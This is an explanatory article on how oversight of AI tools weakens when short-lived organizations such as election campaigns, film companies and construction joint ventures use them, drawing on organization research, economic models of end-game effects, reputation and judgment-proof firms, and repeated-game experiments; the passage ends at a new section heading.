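# Oversight of AI used by short-lived organizations

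## What short-lived organizations are and how they come to use AI

A temporary organization is one that people form for a set task and expect, from the start, to close. Election campaigns, film productions, construction projects and disaster relief operations often take this form. Many last only months, but they can rent powerful artificial intelligence (AI) by the month without employing anyone who could build or inspect it. Most ways of overseeing such tools depend on the organization that uses them to keep records, correct its mistakes, protect its reputation and pay for damage. These safeguards are harder to rely on when the organization closes before the first complaint arrives.

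### What makes an organization temporary

Burke and Morley (2016), in *On temporary organizations*, define a temporary organization as a group of interdependent actors that comes together for a limited time to complete a complex task. Janowicz-Panjaitan, Bakker and Kenis (2009), in *Research on temporary organizations*, reviewed the earlier literature and found much the same features: one task or very few, a selected team, limited time, and a change the work is meant to bring about. But they argued that only the time limit is unique to temporary organizations. Complexity and interdependence tend to accompany it, but many permanent organizations have them too.

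For the oversight of AI, a time limit is a better test of whether an organization is short-lived than the complexity of its task. Burke and Morley's definition arguably excludes two volunteers who form a committee to phone voters for a school-board candidate, because their task is not very complex. But they ought to count, since a rented AI system lets two people make as many calls as a large office once did.

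Janowicz-Panjaitan and colleagues found that researchers use "temporary" in three ways. Some mean short, which works badly as a criterion because certain technical projects run for more than fifteen years. Others mean that the end is set in advance, as a date, an event (such as the completion of a building) or a condition. A narrower version of this second definition adds that the members know about the end and that this knowledge affects how they deal with one another. Janowicz-Panjaitan and colleagues thought this last version the most promising for research. In *Temporary Organizing*, Bakker, DeFillippi and colleagues (2016) also define the word by an end set at the outset, and take "permanent" to mean open-ended, not necessarily everlasting. They add that the actual duration can differ considerably from the plan.

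People who expect an organization to end may behave differently while its work is going on. Once it ends, whether or not anyone expected it to, it can no longer answer questions or pay compensation.

### The legal shell

A temporary organization consists of people and their expectations, but a lawsuit needs a defendant. In film and property development, the defendant is often a single-purpose company, which is a legal entity created for one project, usually with few assets, and wound up afterwards. Lawyers tend to call it a special purpose vehicle.

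Producers form a new company for each picture because it keeps that picture's accounts, taxes and debts apart from those of their other pictures. The American actors' union recommends something of the kind. SAG-AFTRA's *Who Can Be A Signatory?* (2024) advises producers that a business entity is preferable to an individual as the party that signs with the union, partly because it adds protection against liability, and names the limited liability company as the most common choice for films. (On very small productions individuals often sign in their own names, so there is no shell at all.)

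*HMRC made to cry a river over SEIS defeat* (2022), by the law firm RPC, summarizes a British tax dispute that shows how little such a company can consist of. An associated company owned the rights to six script ideas and planned for a separate company to produce each film, an arrangement the tribunal regarded as common in the industry. The company in dispute had issued shares to three investors for about £150,000 in total, including a £10,000 loan that one of them wrote off.

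Property developers have used the same method. *Case law starts to clarify new building safety liability regime* (Ryan and Smith, 2025) describes how a developer sets up a subsidiary with very few assets, completes the project, winds the subsidiary up and moves whatever remains elsewhere in the group. This made recovering money close to impossible until the Building Safety Act 2022 let the High Court hold associated companies liable for certain safety defects. Ashfords' *A guide to building liability orders and information orders* gives the same account of joint venture companies. Economists use the term "judgment-proof" for a party with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause.

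People have good reasons to set up a separate company for each project. Investors in one film do not want to pay for the failure of another, and a lender can see exactly what the money is for. But the legal separation that protects the next project from this one's debts also makes it harder for an injured person to collect from the parent company.

A short-lived organization and its legal entity can end at different times. HMRC's *Film Production Company Manual*, the British tax authority's guidance to its own staff, treats each film as a separate trade. If the company keeps rights in the film, the trade continues for as long as the company exploits them or expects income from them, even after a period with no receipts. A film company can therefore exist for years after the crew has left, and it may still have a director and a bank account but nobody who remembers which software the production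 office used.

Some one-film companies also belong to people who expect to continue after the film. In the dispute that RPC describes, the tribunal accepted that a company able to make only one film at a time, at least at first, could still intend to grow. In *Inferno Films Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2022), the First-tier Tribunal had to decide whether a film company aimed at long-term growth or only at making a single film or a series of individual films, and the company won. Tax relief for investors depended on the answer in both cases, so the companies had a strong reason to present themselves as lasting. Even so, the decisions show that "single-purpose company" and "temporary organization" are different categories, though they overlap heavily.

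### Three near neighbours

A firm may fail after eight months even though its founders meant it to last. Bakker and colleagues object to defining the form by brevity because that would include every venture that was brief by chance. Until the founders of such a firm see failure coming, they have the ordinary motives to protect its reputation. But anyone the firm has harmed is no better off after it fails than the creditor of a dissolved film company, so rules about compensation may have to treat the two alike even where rules about conduct need not.

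A fraud set up to vanish comes close to meeting the definition of a short-lived organization, because its organizers have a task and a planned end. Everyone who deals with a campaign knows the date of the election, so a landlord or printer can ask for payment in advance. The organizers of a fraud conceal their planned end, and their victims believe they are dealing with an organization that will last. An honest single-purpose company and a dishonest one can look identical when they register, so any leniency that lawmakers grant to short-lived organizations is open to both.

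Some short-lived organizations are projects inside a permanent body. *A contingency analysis of precarious organizational temporariness* follows one such project, a branch that a British trade union founded in October 2006 to recruit migrant workers from Eastern Europe. The union never intended to keep the branch, but the closing date moved repeatedly as tasks and funding changed, and the branch closed only in 2012. The union outlasted it. This is by far the easiest case for oversight, because the parent can have the duty to keep records or pay claims from the beginning. Shifting closing dates are a bigger problem in the harder cases, where a rule that takes effect "sixty days before closure" is of little use if nobody knows when closure will be.

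### Four organizations and what they leave behind

A candidate committee, the body that raises and spends a candidate's campaign money, seems the clearest example of a short-lived organization, since the law fixes election day. But some committees continue from one election to the next, and in US federal elections a committee generally cannot close while it has debts. When a long-serving politician's committee stays open, the short-lived organization is the staff of a single campaign.

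The film company meets the definition during the shoot, though its shell may remain afterward to hold the rights. A construction joint venture also meets it if the partners formed it for one building and it ends when the building is complete. The building outlasts the venture by decades, so a defect may appear long after the venture is gone.

An emergency coalition, in which agencies, charities and volunteers combine after a flood or an earthquake, is the hardest to classify. Bakker and colleagues include such "ephemeral organizations" but acknowledge that they may have no fixed date for disbanding. If a condition can serve as the end, as Janowicz-Panjaitan and colleagues allow, the coalition qualifies because it stops when the emergency does. It may have no legal entity of its own, in which case a contract for software belongs to whichever member signed it, possibly a volunteer using a personal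 credit card.

The table sets out the usual pattern at closure. Individual cases vary, and the records column varies most.

| Organization | Name | Bank account | Staff | Records | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate committee | The committee's lapses; the candidate's goes on | Closes after the last bills | Leave soon after the vote | The treasurer keeps the accounts; working files scatter | Candidate, party, consultants, suppliers |
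| Film company | The film's title goes on; few people knew the company's | Nearly empty, unless income from rights still arrives | The crew disperses after the shoot | Contracts go to the producer or distributor; daily files often go nowhere | Producer, studio, unions, careers |
| Construction joint venture | Disappears | Closes; the partners take the remainder | Return to the partner firms or move to other sites | The owner gets the drawings; each partner keeps its own messages | Parent companies, insurers, subcontractors, the building |
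| Emergency coalition | Fades from use | Often never existed | Return to their agencies or ordinary jobs | Each agency holds a part | Agencies, charities, suppliers |

Such organizations may still have a reputation at stake, as the last column suggests. Janowicz-Panjaitan and colleagues cite the economic geographer Gernot Grabher, who held that a project draws its reputation, expertise and legitimacy from the organizations and social circles around it. If so, the people in a project rely on the reputation of others, who will not want it damaged.

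A repeat player is a person or organization that outlives the project and will work on others, such as a consultant, insurer, studio, supplier or union. After a shoot, a SAG-AFTRA representative checks the production's file for anything outstanding before the return of its security deposit can begin. A producer who hopes to hire the union's actors again has a reason to leave that file in order, in addition to getting the deposit back.

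Other researchers stress the isolation of temporary organizations. In *Time matters*, Bakker and Janowicz-Panjaitan (2009) describe members as working in a protective bubble, sheltered from the "shadow of the future", the influence that expected later dealings have on present conduct. That would suggest that members take less care. However, the same chapter reports Robert Sutton's 1987 research on organizations that had announced their own closure. Managers had predicted that effort would fall, but it held steady in some cases and rose in many others. This finding shows that a known end does not automatically make people careless, but it cannot settle the matter, because Sutton's organizations had not been designed to end and effort differs from caution with a risky tool.

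Parent organizations may not survive either. *An island of constancy in a sea of change* (Brookes, Sage and colleagues, 2017) notes that large infrastructure projects may outlive the firms that own and deliver them. It also reports that employees in the United States stay with one employer for an average of 4.6 years, so even companies that last lose the people who remember how a system was set up.

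How much reputation is at stake depends on who carries on after the organization ends and, perhaps more, on what their future partners can find out. A camera operator's next employer will hear about the camera work, but it is uncertain whether anyone will hear that the production office let an AI system handle medical forms. The claim that an organization has no reputation at stake is best tested separately for each organization and each kind of misconduct.

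### A campaign rents a telephone caller

The deployer is the organization that uses an AI system in its own work. The vendor is the company that supplies the AI model or a product built on it, which European Union law calls the "provider". A product can have two vendors if a small firm sells a service that runs on a large firm's model. Oversight covers the ways people can see what the system is doing, stop or correct it, and later establish what happened and who is accountable. Examples include a staff member listening to a sample of calls and a regulator demanding the recordings.

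Suppose a city council candidate sets up a committee in February for an election in November. In August the campaign manager rents an AI service that phones voters, talks to them in a natural voice, answers their questions and records whom they support. The manager sets it up in an afternoon by uploading a list of numbers, writing a page of instructions and entering the committee's card details, which makes the committee a deployer.

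In the last week, the caller gives several hundred people the wrong closing time for the polls because somebody pasted an old leaflet into its instructions. One of them complains in January. By then the manager has a job in another city, the subscription has lapsed, the vendor has deleted the recordings on its normal schedule, and the committee has forty dollars in its account. The error wasn't deliberate, but nobody is left whose job is to find out how many voters heard the wrong time.

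A company that made such calls all year would probably have caught the mistake in an earlier month, or at least corrected it for the next. It would have someone to take complaints, customers to lose and money to pay for its mistakes. An annual audit might also reach the company, but the committee was going to exist for less than a year.

Other short-lived organizations acquire AI with even less thought. A contractor arrives with a personal subscription, or an update adds an AI feature to software the office already uses, and the people in charge may not realize that they have become a deployer. Strangers who must start work at once tend to rely on what researchers call swift trust, assuming that each person is competent because of their role. They may well trust a tool that a colleague brings in the same way.

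Some of those involved in the telephone calls are still operating in January. The vendor is selling the AI caller to other campaigns, the consultant who recommended it has new clients, and the party is choosing its next candidates. None of them had a duty to deal with the complaint, and perhaps none had the information to do so. Which checks on the use of AI depend on an organization lasting, and what can replace them when it does not?

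## What economic theory predicts when an organization has a known end date

Fear of losing clients and fear of paying for damage both give a lasting company a selfish reason to use a risky tool carefully. Economists have modelled both incentives, usually for online sellers, power plants or oil tankers. Both weaken as an organization nears its end, but for different reasons, so a measure that restores one may not strengthen the other.

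### What a good name is worth with nine months left

The basic argument in *Seller Reputation*, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis's 2008 survey of the economic research, is that a seller who could gain by cheating one buyer refrains because other buyers will hear of it and stay away. How well this works depends on how unsure buyers are about the seller, how quickly they learn from what happens, how much the seller values later dealings and how strongly demand responds to reputation.

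A small model makes the premises visible. Suppose an organization can skip a precaution, such as having a second person read an AI caller's instructions before each round of calls, and thereby save an amount g. Its clients discover the omission with probability p and then take away business worth v in every later period. The organization values money less the longer it must wait, so each period of delay multiplies a sum by d, a number a little below one. If n periods remain after the present one, taking the precaution pays as long as

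g ≤ p·v·(d + d² + … + dⁿ)

The left side is the certain saving today, and the right side is the expected loss of future business. For an organization with no end date, the sum in brackets equals d/(1 − d).

If g = 40, p = 0.2, v = 30 and d = 0.95, with money in thousands of dollars, the right side is 114 when there is no end date, almost three times the cost of the precaution. With nine periods left it is 42.2, so the precaution is barely worth its cost. With eight left it is 38.4, and a manager who cares only about money stops taking the precaution, even though the tool is as dangerous as before. Economists use the term "end-game effect" for this fall in cooperation or care as a known last period approaches. If each period is a month, a campaign that opens in February for a November election has nine periods left at the start and eight in March.

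The incentive to take the precaution depends on detection as well as the end date. If p doubles to 0.4, the organization keeps up the precaution until only three periods remain, so better detection can partly substitute for a longer life. Slow detection weakens the incentive, since a campaign that closed in November loses nothing from a complaint that arrives in January. The formula assumes that clients learn of the omission at once. If the news takes four extra periods to reach them, an organization with nine periods left risks only the last five periods of business, and the right side drops from 42.2 to 21.0.

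It also matters whether the closing date is known. If an organization has no set closing date but runs a 5% risk of closing in each period, its future business is worth less than a permanent firm's, but that value does not shrink over time. The right side stays at about 55.5, so the precaution always pays. At a 10% risk it stays at about 35.4, and the precaution never pays. An uncertain end therefore helps sustain the precaution in organizations that can expect a fairly long life, but does little in those that will probably close within ten periods.

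### How the last day can affect the first

The formula treats v as fixed, which makes its prediction too optimistic. Clients who can reason ahead know that the organization will skip the precaution in its last period, when it has nothing further to lose, so they will then pay only what careless work is worth, whatever its record. But if a good record doesn't raise the price in the last period, the organization has no reason to protect it in the period before, and clients can work that out too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first day. This argument, called backward induction, implies that nobody should trust a project with a known end at any time, a much bleaker prediction than nine careless months.

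Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small change in assumptions can overturn the prediction that players who know when the game ends will never cooperate. In the prisoners' dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. In the paper's version, each player earns 1 per stage if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, that player earns a (more than 1) and the other gets b (less than 0). If both know how many stages there will be, backward induction predicts that they will cheat at every one. Kreps and colleagues found this disturbing, since people in experiments commonly cooperated for at least part of the game.

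Suppose a client thinks there is a slight chance, δ, that the contractor follows a "tit-for-tat" rule, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. If a calculating contractor cheats early, the client learns that the contractor isn't following this rule. Both players then know how the rest of the game will go, and the contractor earns nothing more from it, so cheating brings a one-time gain of at most *a*. Cooperating keeps that possibility open, and a client who may be facing a tit-for-tat player has good reason to cooperate too. The value of continued cooperation grows with the number of stages left, while the gain from cheating does not, so with enough stages left even a calculating contractor cooperates.

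This limits the number of stages with cheating, however long the game is. If the players avoid equilibria that they could both improve on, nobody cheats while more than 1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ stages remain. With a = 1.5, b = −1 and δ = 0.1, that is 73 stages, so two firms that will deal with each other a thousand times can expect cooperation for more than nine tenths of the relationship. A campaign with forty weekly stages has fewer than 73, so the result does not guarantee cooperation at any stage.

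Kreps and colleagues point out that their bound is loose. With the same payoffs and a client who is certain of facing tit-for-tat, the bound allows for cheating in the last ten stages, although cheating should occur only in the final one. So cooperation may well last for most of a short project. But the usual summary of the paper, that cooperation lasts until near the end, is firmly reassuring only when "near the end" is a small part of the project.

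Uncertainty about the end date can have a similar effect. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, cooperation becomes possible when the number of rounds falls even very slightly short of common knowledge. (Something is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without limit.) Building projects overrun, and the people on them often disagree about when they will finish, whereas an election date is very close to common knowledge. Other things equal, the end-game effect should therefore be sharper in a campaign than on a building site.

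### New names, and names for sale

An organizer can also shed a bad reputation before any end date arrives. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models people who meet strangers online and can take new names. Each pair plays a prisoners' dilemma in which two cooperators get 1 each, two cheats get 0, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. When names are permanent, players can welcome newcomers and punish anyone whose record shows cheating, but a player who can change names freely can cheat for 2, come back as a newcomer, and cheat again.

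Distrust of newcomers restores most of the cooperation. Suppose established players take advantage of each newcomer once, and the newcomer puts up with it. Anyone who changes names then loses 1 at the next meeting instead of gaining 1. That difference of 2 outweighs the extra 1 from cheating, at least for a player who is likely to stay. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium can do substantially better than such "dues", provided there are a few malicious players or occasional mistakes. Honest newcomers are worse off under this arrangement because dishonest players can easily pass for them.

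A company formed for one film or one building gives the people behind it a cheap new name in this sense. Landlords and printers who ask it for payment in advance are charging it a newcomer's dues. Friedman and Resnick considered two gentler arrangements. An entry fee lets others trust newcomers, but it keeps out people who have little to gain. Alternatively, an authority could issue each person a single anonymous identifier for each social arena, so that a bad record would follow its owner. A public register of the people behind single-purpose companies would have much the same effect, with less privacy.

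None of this removes the end-game effect. Friedman and Resnick assume that players do not know when they will leave, and they concede in a footnote that players who choose when to leave may well defect before they go.

An owner who can sell the organization's name has a reason to protect it even on the last day. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled firms whose only asset is their name and found that people will trade names even when the model has a fixed end, as long as customers cannot see the change of owner. Tadelis's later *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* added the owner's effort. In this model, old owners have as strong a reason to work hard as young ones because they will soon sell the name, whereas career concerns normally fade as retirement approaches.

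Other economists doubt how far the argument applies. According to an earlier abstract of *The Market for Reputations*, the market can collapse if changes of ownership become public, but Hakenes and Peitz (2004) built a model in which a reputation keeps its price even when customers can see that the owner has changed. Filipovich (2000) compared several model economies and found that trade in names did not improve the quality of what people bought and could make trade worse. Even in Tadelis's first model, good owners are not the only buyers of good names.

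Most temporary organizations have no name they could sell. Nobody will pay for the name of a candidate's committee after the vote, or for the name of a film company whose audience knows only the film's title. The argument about saleable names does fit a builder or production house that puts its own brand on one project after another. But if that parent sets up a new company for each job and doesn't put its brand on it, everyone else loses the protection that a saleable name would give them.

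### Careers, clients and conscience

The people who run a project have careers after it ends, so they can have a reputation to protect even when the organization does not. Suppose that checking the AI caller's instructions takes effort worth 2 to a campaign manager, and that a known lapse would reduce the manager's pay by 3 in each of 60 later periods. If there is a 5% chance that future employers learn of the lapse and connect it with this manager, the same formula gives an expected loss of about 2.7, which makes checking worthwhile. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is about 1.6, which is too small to justify the effort. A long career therefore encourages checking only if future employers are likely enough to link the lapse to the manager. When a contractor brings in a tool on a personal subscription, it may be hard to tell afterwards who was responsible.

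Careers also end, and *Something to Prove* (Bar-Isaac, 2004) argues that people work for their own reputation when young and for their firm's when old. Someone with an established name who works alone has little left to prove, but can still have a reason to make an effort after hiring juniors whose reputations are uncertain and who may later buy the firm. A film crew or campaign staff has many juniors but no lasting firm for them to buy. Career concerns may therefore discipline an ambitious assistant more than the veteran in charge, which is a problem if the veteran decides how the organization uses AI.

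Clients who see the end coming may protect themselves by inspecting the work, holding back part of the price or writing the precaution into the contract. This weakens the case for expecting every short project to go badly, because the foresight that destroys trust in backward induction also gives clients a reason to supervise. That foresight does much less to protect outsiders. A voter who is told the wrong closing time has no contract with the committee and cannot withdraw business from it in December. In the formula, v measures what the organization loses, which may have little to do with how much harm it did.

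Some people also take care because they think it is right. Kreps and colleagues allowed for this in a second model, where each player thinks there is a small chance that the other "enjoys" cooperating with a cooperator. Both may then cooperate until the last few stages. But each must be unsure about the other, and cheating throughout remains possible because each cooperates only if they expect the other to. A few conscientious people can therefore support good conduct among colleagues who care only about money, but they can't guarantee it. Conscientious people also need to know something about the danger. A volunteer who believes the vendor has already checked the instructions may see no need to check them again.

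### When the company cannot pay

The threat of a lawsuit might replace the threat of lost business, since a court can order a company to pay even if it will never have another client, but only if the company has enough assets to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why. An injurer with 30,000 dollars loses the same amount whether the court awards 30,000 or 100,000, so a selfish injurer ignores the other 70,000 when deciding how much care to take.

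Suppose a precaution costs 100,000 and cuts the chance of a 10 million harm from 4% to 1%. It prevents 300,000 of expected harm, three times its cost. But a company with assets of 500,000 can lose no more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only 15,000 (3% of 500,000). A company gains financially from the precaution only if its assets exceed about 3.3 million.

Lack of assets also affects whether a company uses a dangerous tool at all. With the precaution in place, the tool costs society 200,000, half for the precaution and half in remaining expected harm, so it is worth using only if its benefits exceed that figure. The poor company will skip the precaution and face an expected penalty of 20,000, which is 4% of its assets, so it will use the tool for any benefit above 20,000. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing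 billions in losses because the most it can lose is its hundred million in assets.

Shavell distinguished between two legal rules. Strict liability makes an injurer pay for any harm it causes, while negligence makes it pay only if it took less than proper care. Negligence gives a stronger incentive because a careful injurer pays nothing. If the 100,000 precaution counts as proper care, taking it removes the company's whole 4% risk of paying. The company will then take the precaution if its assets exceed 2.5 million, compared with 3.3 million under strict liability. The company with 500,000 in assets still will not. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, also found that the two rules give different incentives to an injurer who cannot pay in full.

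The same lack of assets discourages a company from buying insurance. If the company with 500,000 bought cover for the full 10 million, 95 percent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's model, an injurer below a certain level of wealth buys no cover, even if it dislikes risk. Lawmakers can require insurance or other financial security, but if the insurer cannot observe how careful its customer is, compulsory cover may make the customer less careful, because its own small assets are no longer at risk.

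*The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) discusses an influential objection by Beard to the claim that poor companies take too little care. A company that an accident would bankrupt loses all its money in the accident, including whatever it saved by being careless. Money spent on care therefore costs it slightly less than face value, which in some cases could lead it to take enough care or even too much. In the example above, the effect is tiny. The company would have lost the 100,000 anyway only in the 1% of cases where the accident happens despite the precaution, so the discount is worth 1,000.

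van 't Veld and colleagues went further and argued that the objection fails for companies financed by their shareholders. Such a company would not leave spare money lying around for an accident to destroy. It would pay the money out to its owners first, and then each dollar spent on care would cost the owners a full dollar. On this view low assets are partly a choice. They cite figures for ocean-going oil tankers trading in the United States: companies that owned only one ship held 29.6% of the tankers in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Some shippers were splitting up their fleets as Congress removed most limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, though the figures cannot show how much of the rise came before the new law.

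### No money and no future

The judgment-proof problem, which concerns how much an organization can pay, is separate from the question of whether it will still exist when the claim arrives. If the company with 500,000 has only a 30% chance of still existing then, and its owners keep whatever they took out, the value of the precaution to it falls from 15,000 to 4,500. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that economists had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" as synonyms, and propose distinguishing them.

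The arithmetic supports them. The table shows what the 100,000 precaution is worth to a company in four situations.

| Company's assets | Certain to exist when the claim arrives | 30% chance of existing |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 15,000 | 4,500 |
| 10 million or more | 300,000 | 90,000 |

A company that could pay for all the harm it causes will still skip precautions if it expects to be gone. Neither wealth nor a long life is enough on its own. A small family firm that has served the same clients for twenty years may have almost nothing a court could take, yet it has every reason to protect its name. A well-funded campaign in October has millions in the bank but no future after the vote, and it may have spent the money by the time anyone sues.

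*A Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon* (Martin, 2021) describes two customers whose cases show different ways a claim can fail. Heather Oberdorf lost the sight of one eye when a defective dog collar snapped. The seller stopped trading on Amazon soon afterwards, and neither she nor Amazon could find it, though it may have had plenty of money. Albert Stokes died when his motorcycle helmet came off in a collision. His family found the helmet's manufacturer and won $1.9 million in court, but the manufacturer had not paid by August 2018.

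*Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation* (Mason and Swanson, 1996) points out that limited liability protects shareholders in two ways. At any moment, they can lose only what the company owns, and claimants can demand payment only for damage that has already occurred. Owners who expect harm to appear years later can therefore take their profits and close the company first. Mason and Swanson found that this can be the most profitable plan, and their simulations suggested that it is most tempting where spending on care does little to prevent the harm.

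They also report an objection by Mark Roe, who thought that the managerial structure of modern corporations would make such planned liquidations uncommon. That seems plausible for a large corporation, whose managers would be closing down their own jobs. It is less reassuring about a single-purpose company, whose managers will leave when the project ends anyway. Its owners don't need to plan a strategic liquidation, because closing the company on its ordinary schedule has the same effect.

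### Refusing to help

If neither clients nor courts can discipline the organization, the law can hold liable others whose help the organization needs. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate, and asked when the law should make them liable for failing to do so. The standard example is an accountant who refuses to approve false accounts. Kraakman set four conditions for this liability. There must be serious misconduct that workable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter, and the gatekeeper must lack enough reason of its own to stop it. The gatekeeper must be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers. Legal rules must also be able to make the gatekeeper detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

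A judgment-proof company that will close in the spring meets the condition about penalties almost by definition. A vendor of AI telephone calls may also have little reason of its own to intervene, since it collects the same subscription from careful and careless customers. The condition about alternatives is much harder to satisfy. If one vendor turns a campaign away, the campaign can rent a similar service the same afternoon from another, perhaps one that asks fewer questions. A refusal has more effect when the organization cannot easily go elsewhere, as when a union represents most of the actors a film needs or a single lender finances the building.

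Detection is a separate problem because the vendor can see the instructions that the customer uploads but may not know when the polls close in a particular town, while the local party knows the closing time but may never see the instructions.

Gilson (1990), writing about lawyers and abusive lawsuits, raised two practical questions, whether lawyers will want to be gatekeepers and whether clients will let them. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, explains why both are in doubt. Clients pay the gatekeepers who are supposed to watch them, gatekeepers may work harder at escaping blame than at preventing harm, and when several work on the same transaction, each may leave a gap that it expects another to cover.

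A vendor ought to find it easier to refuse a client that will soon disappear, because that client has no later fees to offer. But campaigns often come through consultants who will bring other clients next year. The vendor then depends on the consultant, and may lose the consultant's business for good by turning away one small committee.

Martin would make Amazon liable for a defective product if it could control the seller's access to its platform and profited directly from the sale. Amazon would then have a reason to admit only sellers who could afford to reimburse it. That would help people in Oberdorf's position, but it would also shut out some honest sellers with little money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes the same drawback in laws that require minimum assets. The drawback could be considerable for short-lived organizations,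 since a volunteer relief group may have as little money as a careless company.

Gatekeepers might instead report suspected wrongdoing to a regulator and receive immunity in return. Tuch examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that would require this, modelled on the rules against money laundering. The regulator could then combine partial information from several gatekeepers. Tuch worries that broad immunity may lead a gatekeeper to stop checking once it has sent its report, while narrow immunity would make reporting one more burden and might even increase the gatekeeper's exposure. Tuch still supports the proposal, and would also encourage gatekeepers on the same transaction to share information with one another, since each may know too little to suspect anything alone. In a campaign's last week, they would have only a few days to share it.

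## Experiments and statistics on people and firms with little future to lose

Economists have tested these predictions on students in laboratories, small oil producers in Texas and mayors in Brazil. None of this research concerned AI, and a small oil company is not designed to end. But researchers can change the end date in a laboratory while holding everything else fixed, and a change in the law can show what companies do once they can no longer avoid paying for the damage they cause.

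### Games with a known last round

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had pairs of students at New York University play the game for a number of rounds known in advance. The students then changed partners and started again, 20 or 30 times in a session. Two players who cooperated earned 51 points each per round, and two who cheated earned 39 each. In an easy version, a player who cheated a cooperator earned 63 and left the other with 22. In a difficult version, the cheater earned 87 and the cooperator 5. Each student played only one version, in games that were always four rounds long or always eight.

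Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any of these games. The table shows how students played from their sixteenth game onward, by which time they had plenty of practice.

| Version | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in last round | Cooperated, all rounds | Average round of first cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 19.5% | 3.2% | 9.0% | 1.3 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 57.1% | 4.0% | 33.2% | 3.1 |
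| Easy, 4 rounds | 45.2% | 3.8% | 21.2% | 1.7 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 88.2% | 3.0% | 55.2% | 5.3 |

Almost nobody cooperated in the last round of any version, which is the end-game effect. Cooperation in the first round varied greatly, but for the same payoffs it was always higher in the longer game. Researchers had often attributed this to the difficulty of reasoning backward through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues suspected instead that a longer game makes cooperation worth more.

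Suppose a player considers only two plans, cheating throughout or cooperating until the partner cheats, and believes the partner has chosen one of them too. In the easy four-round game, two cooperators earn 204 points each. A player who always cheats against a cooperator earns 63 points in the first round and 39 in each of the other three, for a total of 180, which is 24 fewer than by cooperating. If the partner always cheats, trying to cooperate earns 17 points less than cheating. Cooperation is therefore worth trying if the chance of a cooperative partner is above 17/41, or about 41%. The threshold is the same in the difficult eight-round game and falls to 19% in the easy eight-round game. In the difficult four-round game, the two plans earn the same even if the partner is certain to be cooperative.

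Embrey and colleagues found no significant difference in initial cooperation between the eight-round game with the 41% threshold and the four-round one. The longer game should have begun with more cooperation if length mattered because people cannot reason far ahead. This result is mildly encouraging for short-lived organizations, because a campaign's payoffs can be changed even though its length is fixed. For example, a film producer who pays part of a contractor's fee on completion makes early cheating less attractive.

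Cooperation also broke down earlier as students gained experience. In the easy eight-round game, it lasted about six rounds at first and four or five by the end of the session. The most common point of breakdown moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. Students were learning to cooperate up to some chosen round and then cheat. The share of play that fitted such a plan rose from 57% in their first game to 89% in their last.

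This explains why earlier experiments seemed to contradict one another. Selten and Stoecker found that players learned to cheat earlier, while Andreoni and Miller found that they learned to cheat later. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and cheating. As they learn to follow a plan, they at first cooperate more in the early rounds, even while the round in which they plan to start cheating moves earlier. Either change could have the larger effect on the averages, depending on the payoffs and how many games the researchers ran.

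Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated a thousand games to see where the process might lead. First-round cooperation stayed above 80% in the easy eight-round version but soon fell below 10% in the other three. They also describe an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Cooperation mostly stabilized after the first week because about 40% of the players never cheated first, even though this cost them money.

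On this evidence alone, a consultant on a fifteenth campaign is a greater worry than a volunteer on a first, because the consultant has had much more practice at judging when to stop cooperating. But consultants carry a record with them, which the students did not do when they changed partners. Embrey and colleagues cite work by Kamei and Putterman in which players could choose their partners. When players could see enough of one another's past conduct, cooperation rose with experience despite repeated end-game effects. Embrey and colleagues also cite Kagel and McGee, who found that two-person teams began cheating earlier than individuals did, so an organization may behave worse than its members would alone.

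### When nobody knows which round is last

The previous section's formula implied that an uncertain closing date protects cooperation better than a known one, at least when the organization can expect a reasonably long life. Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested this with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was one half or three quarters, for an expected length of two or four rounds. In the other sessions, the games lasted exactly two or four rounds, so the expected lengths matched and only the certainty of the end differed.

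After the first three games, in which students were still learning, 46.2% cooperated in the first round of games with an expected length of four rounds, compared with 34.6% in games with a fixed length of four. By the fourth round, the rates had fallen to 34.6% and 10.6%. In the shorter games, the rates differed from the start, at 30.9% and 13.3% in the first round and 26.1% and 6.9% in the second. Students cooperated about as rarely in a known last round as when they met only once, which was about 10% of the time.

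An uncertain end did not encourage cooperation under all payoffs. Dal Bó chose two sets of payoffs so that, with a one-half chance of the game continuing, theory allowed lasting cooperation under the first set but not the second. Both players cooperated in 18.8% of rounds under the first set and 3.2% under the second.

A building project whose completion date keeps slipping is more like the game with the die, and a campaign is more like the fixed-length game. This difference could matter for supervision because a campaign manager can predict which weeks will be the worst. However, students in the experiments cheated only their partners, who could retaliate if there was another round. A misinformed voter has no such chance. The experiments therefore bear most directly on how members of a short-lived organization treat one another and their suppliers, and much less on how they treat the public.

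### Care when a stranger bears the loss

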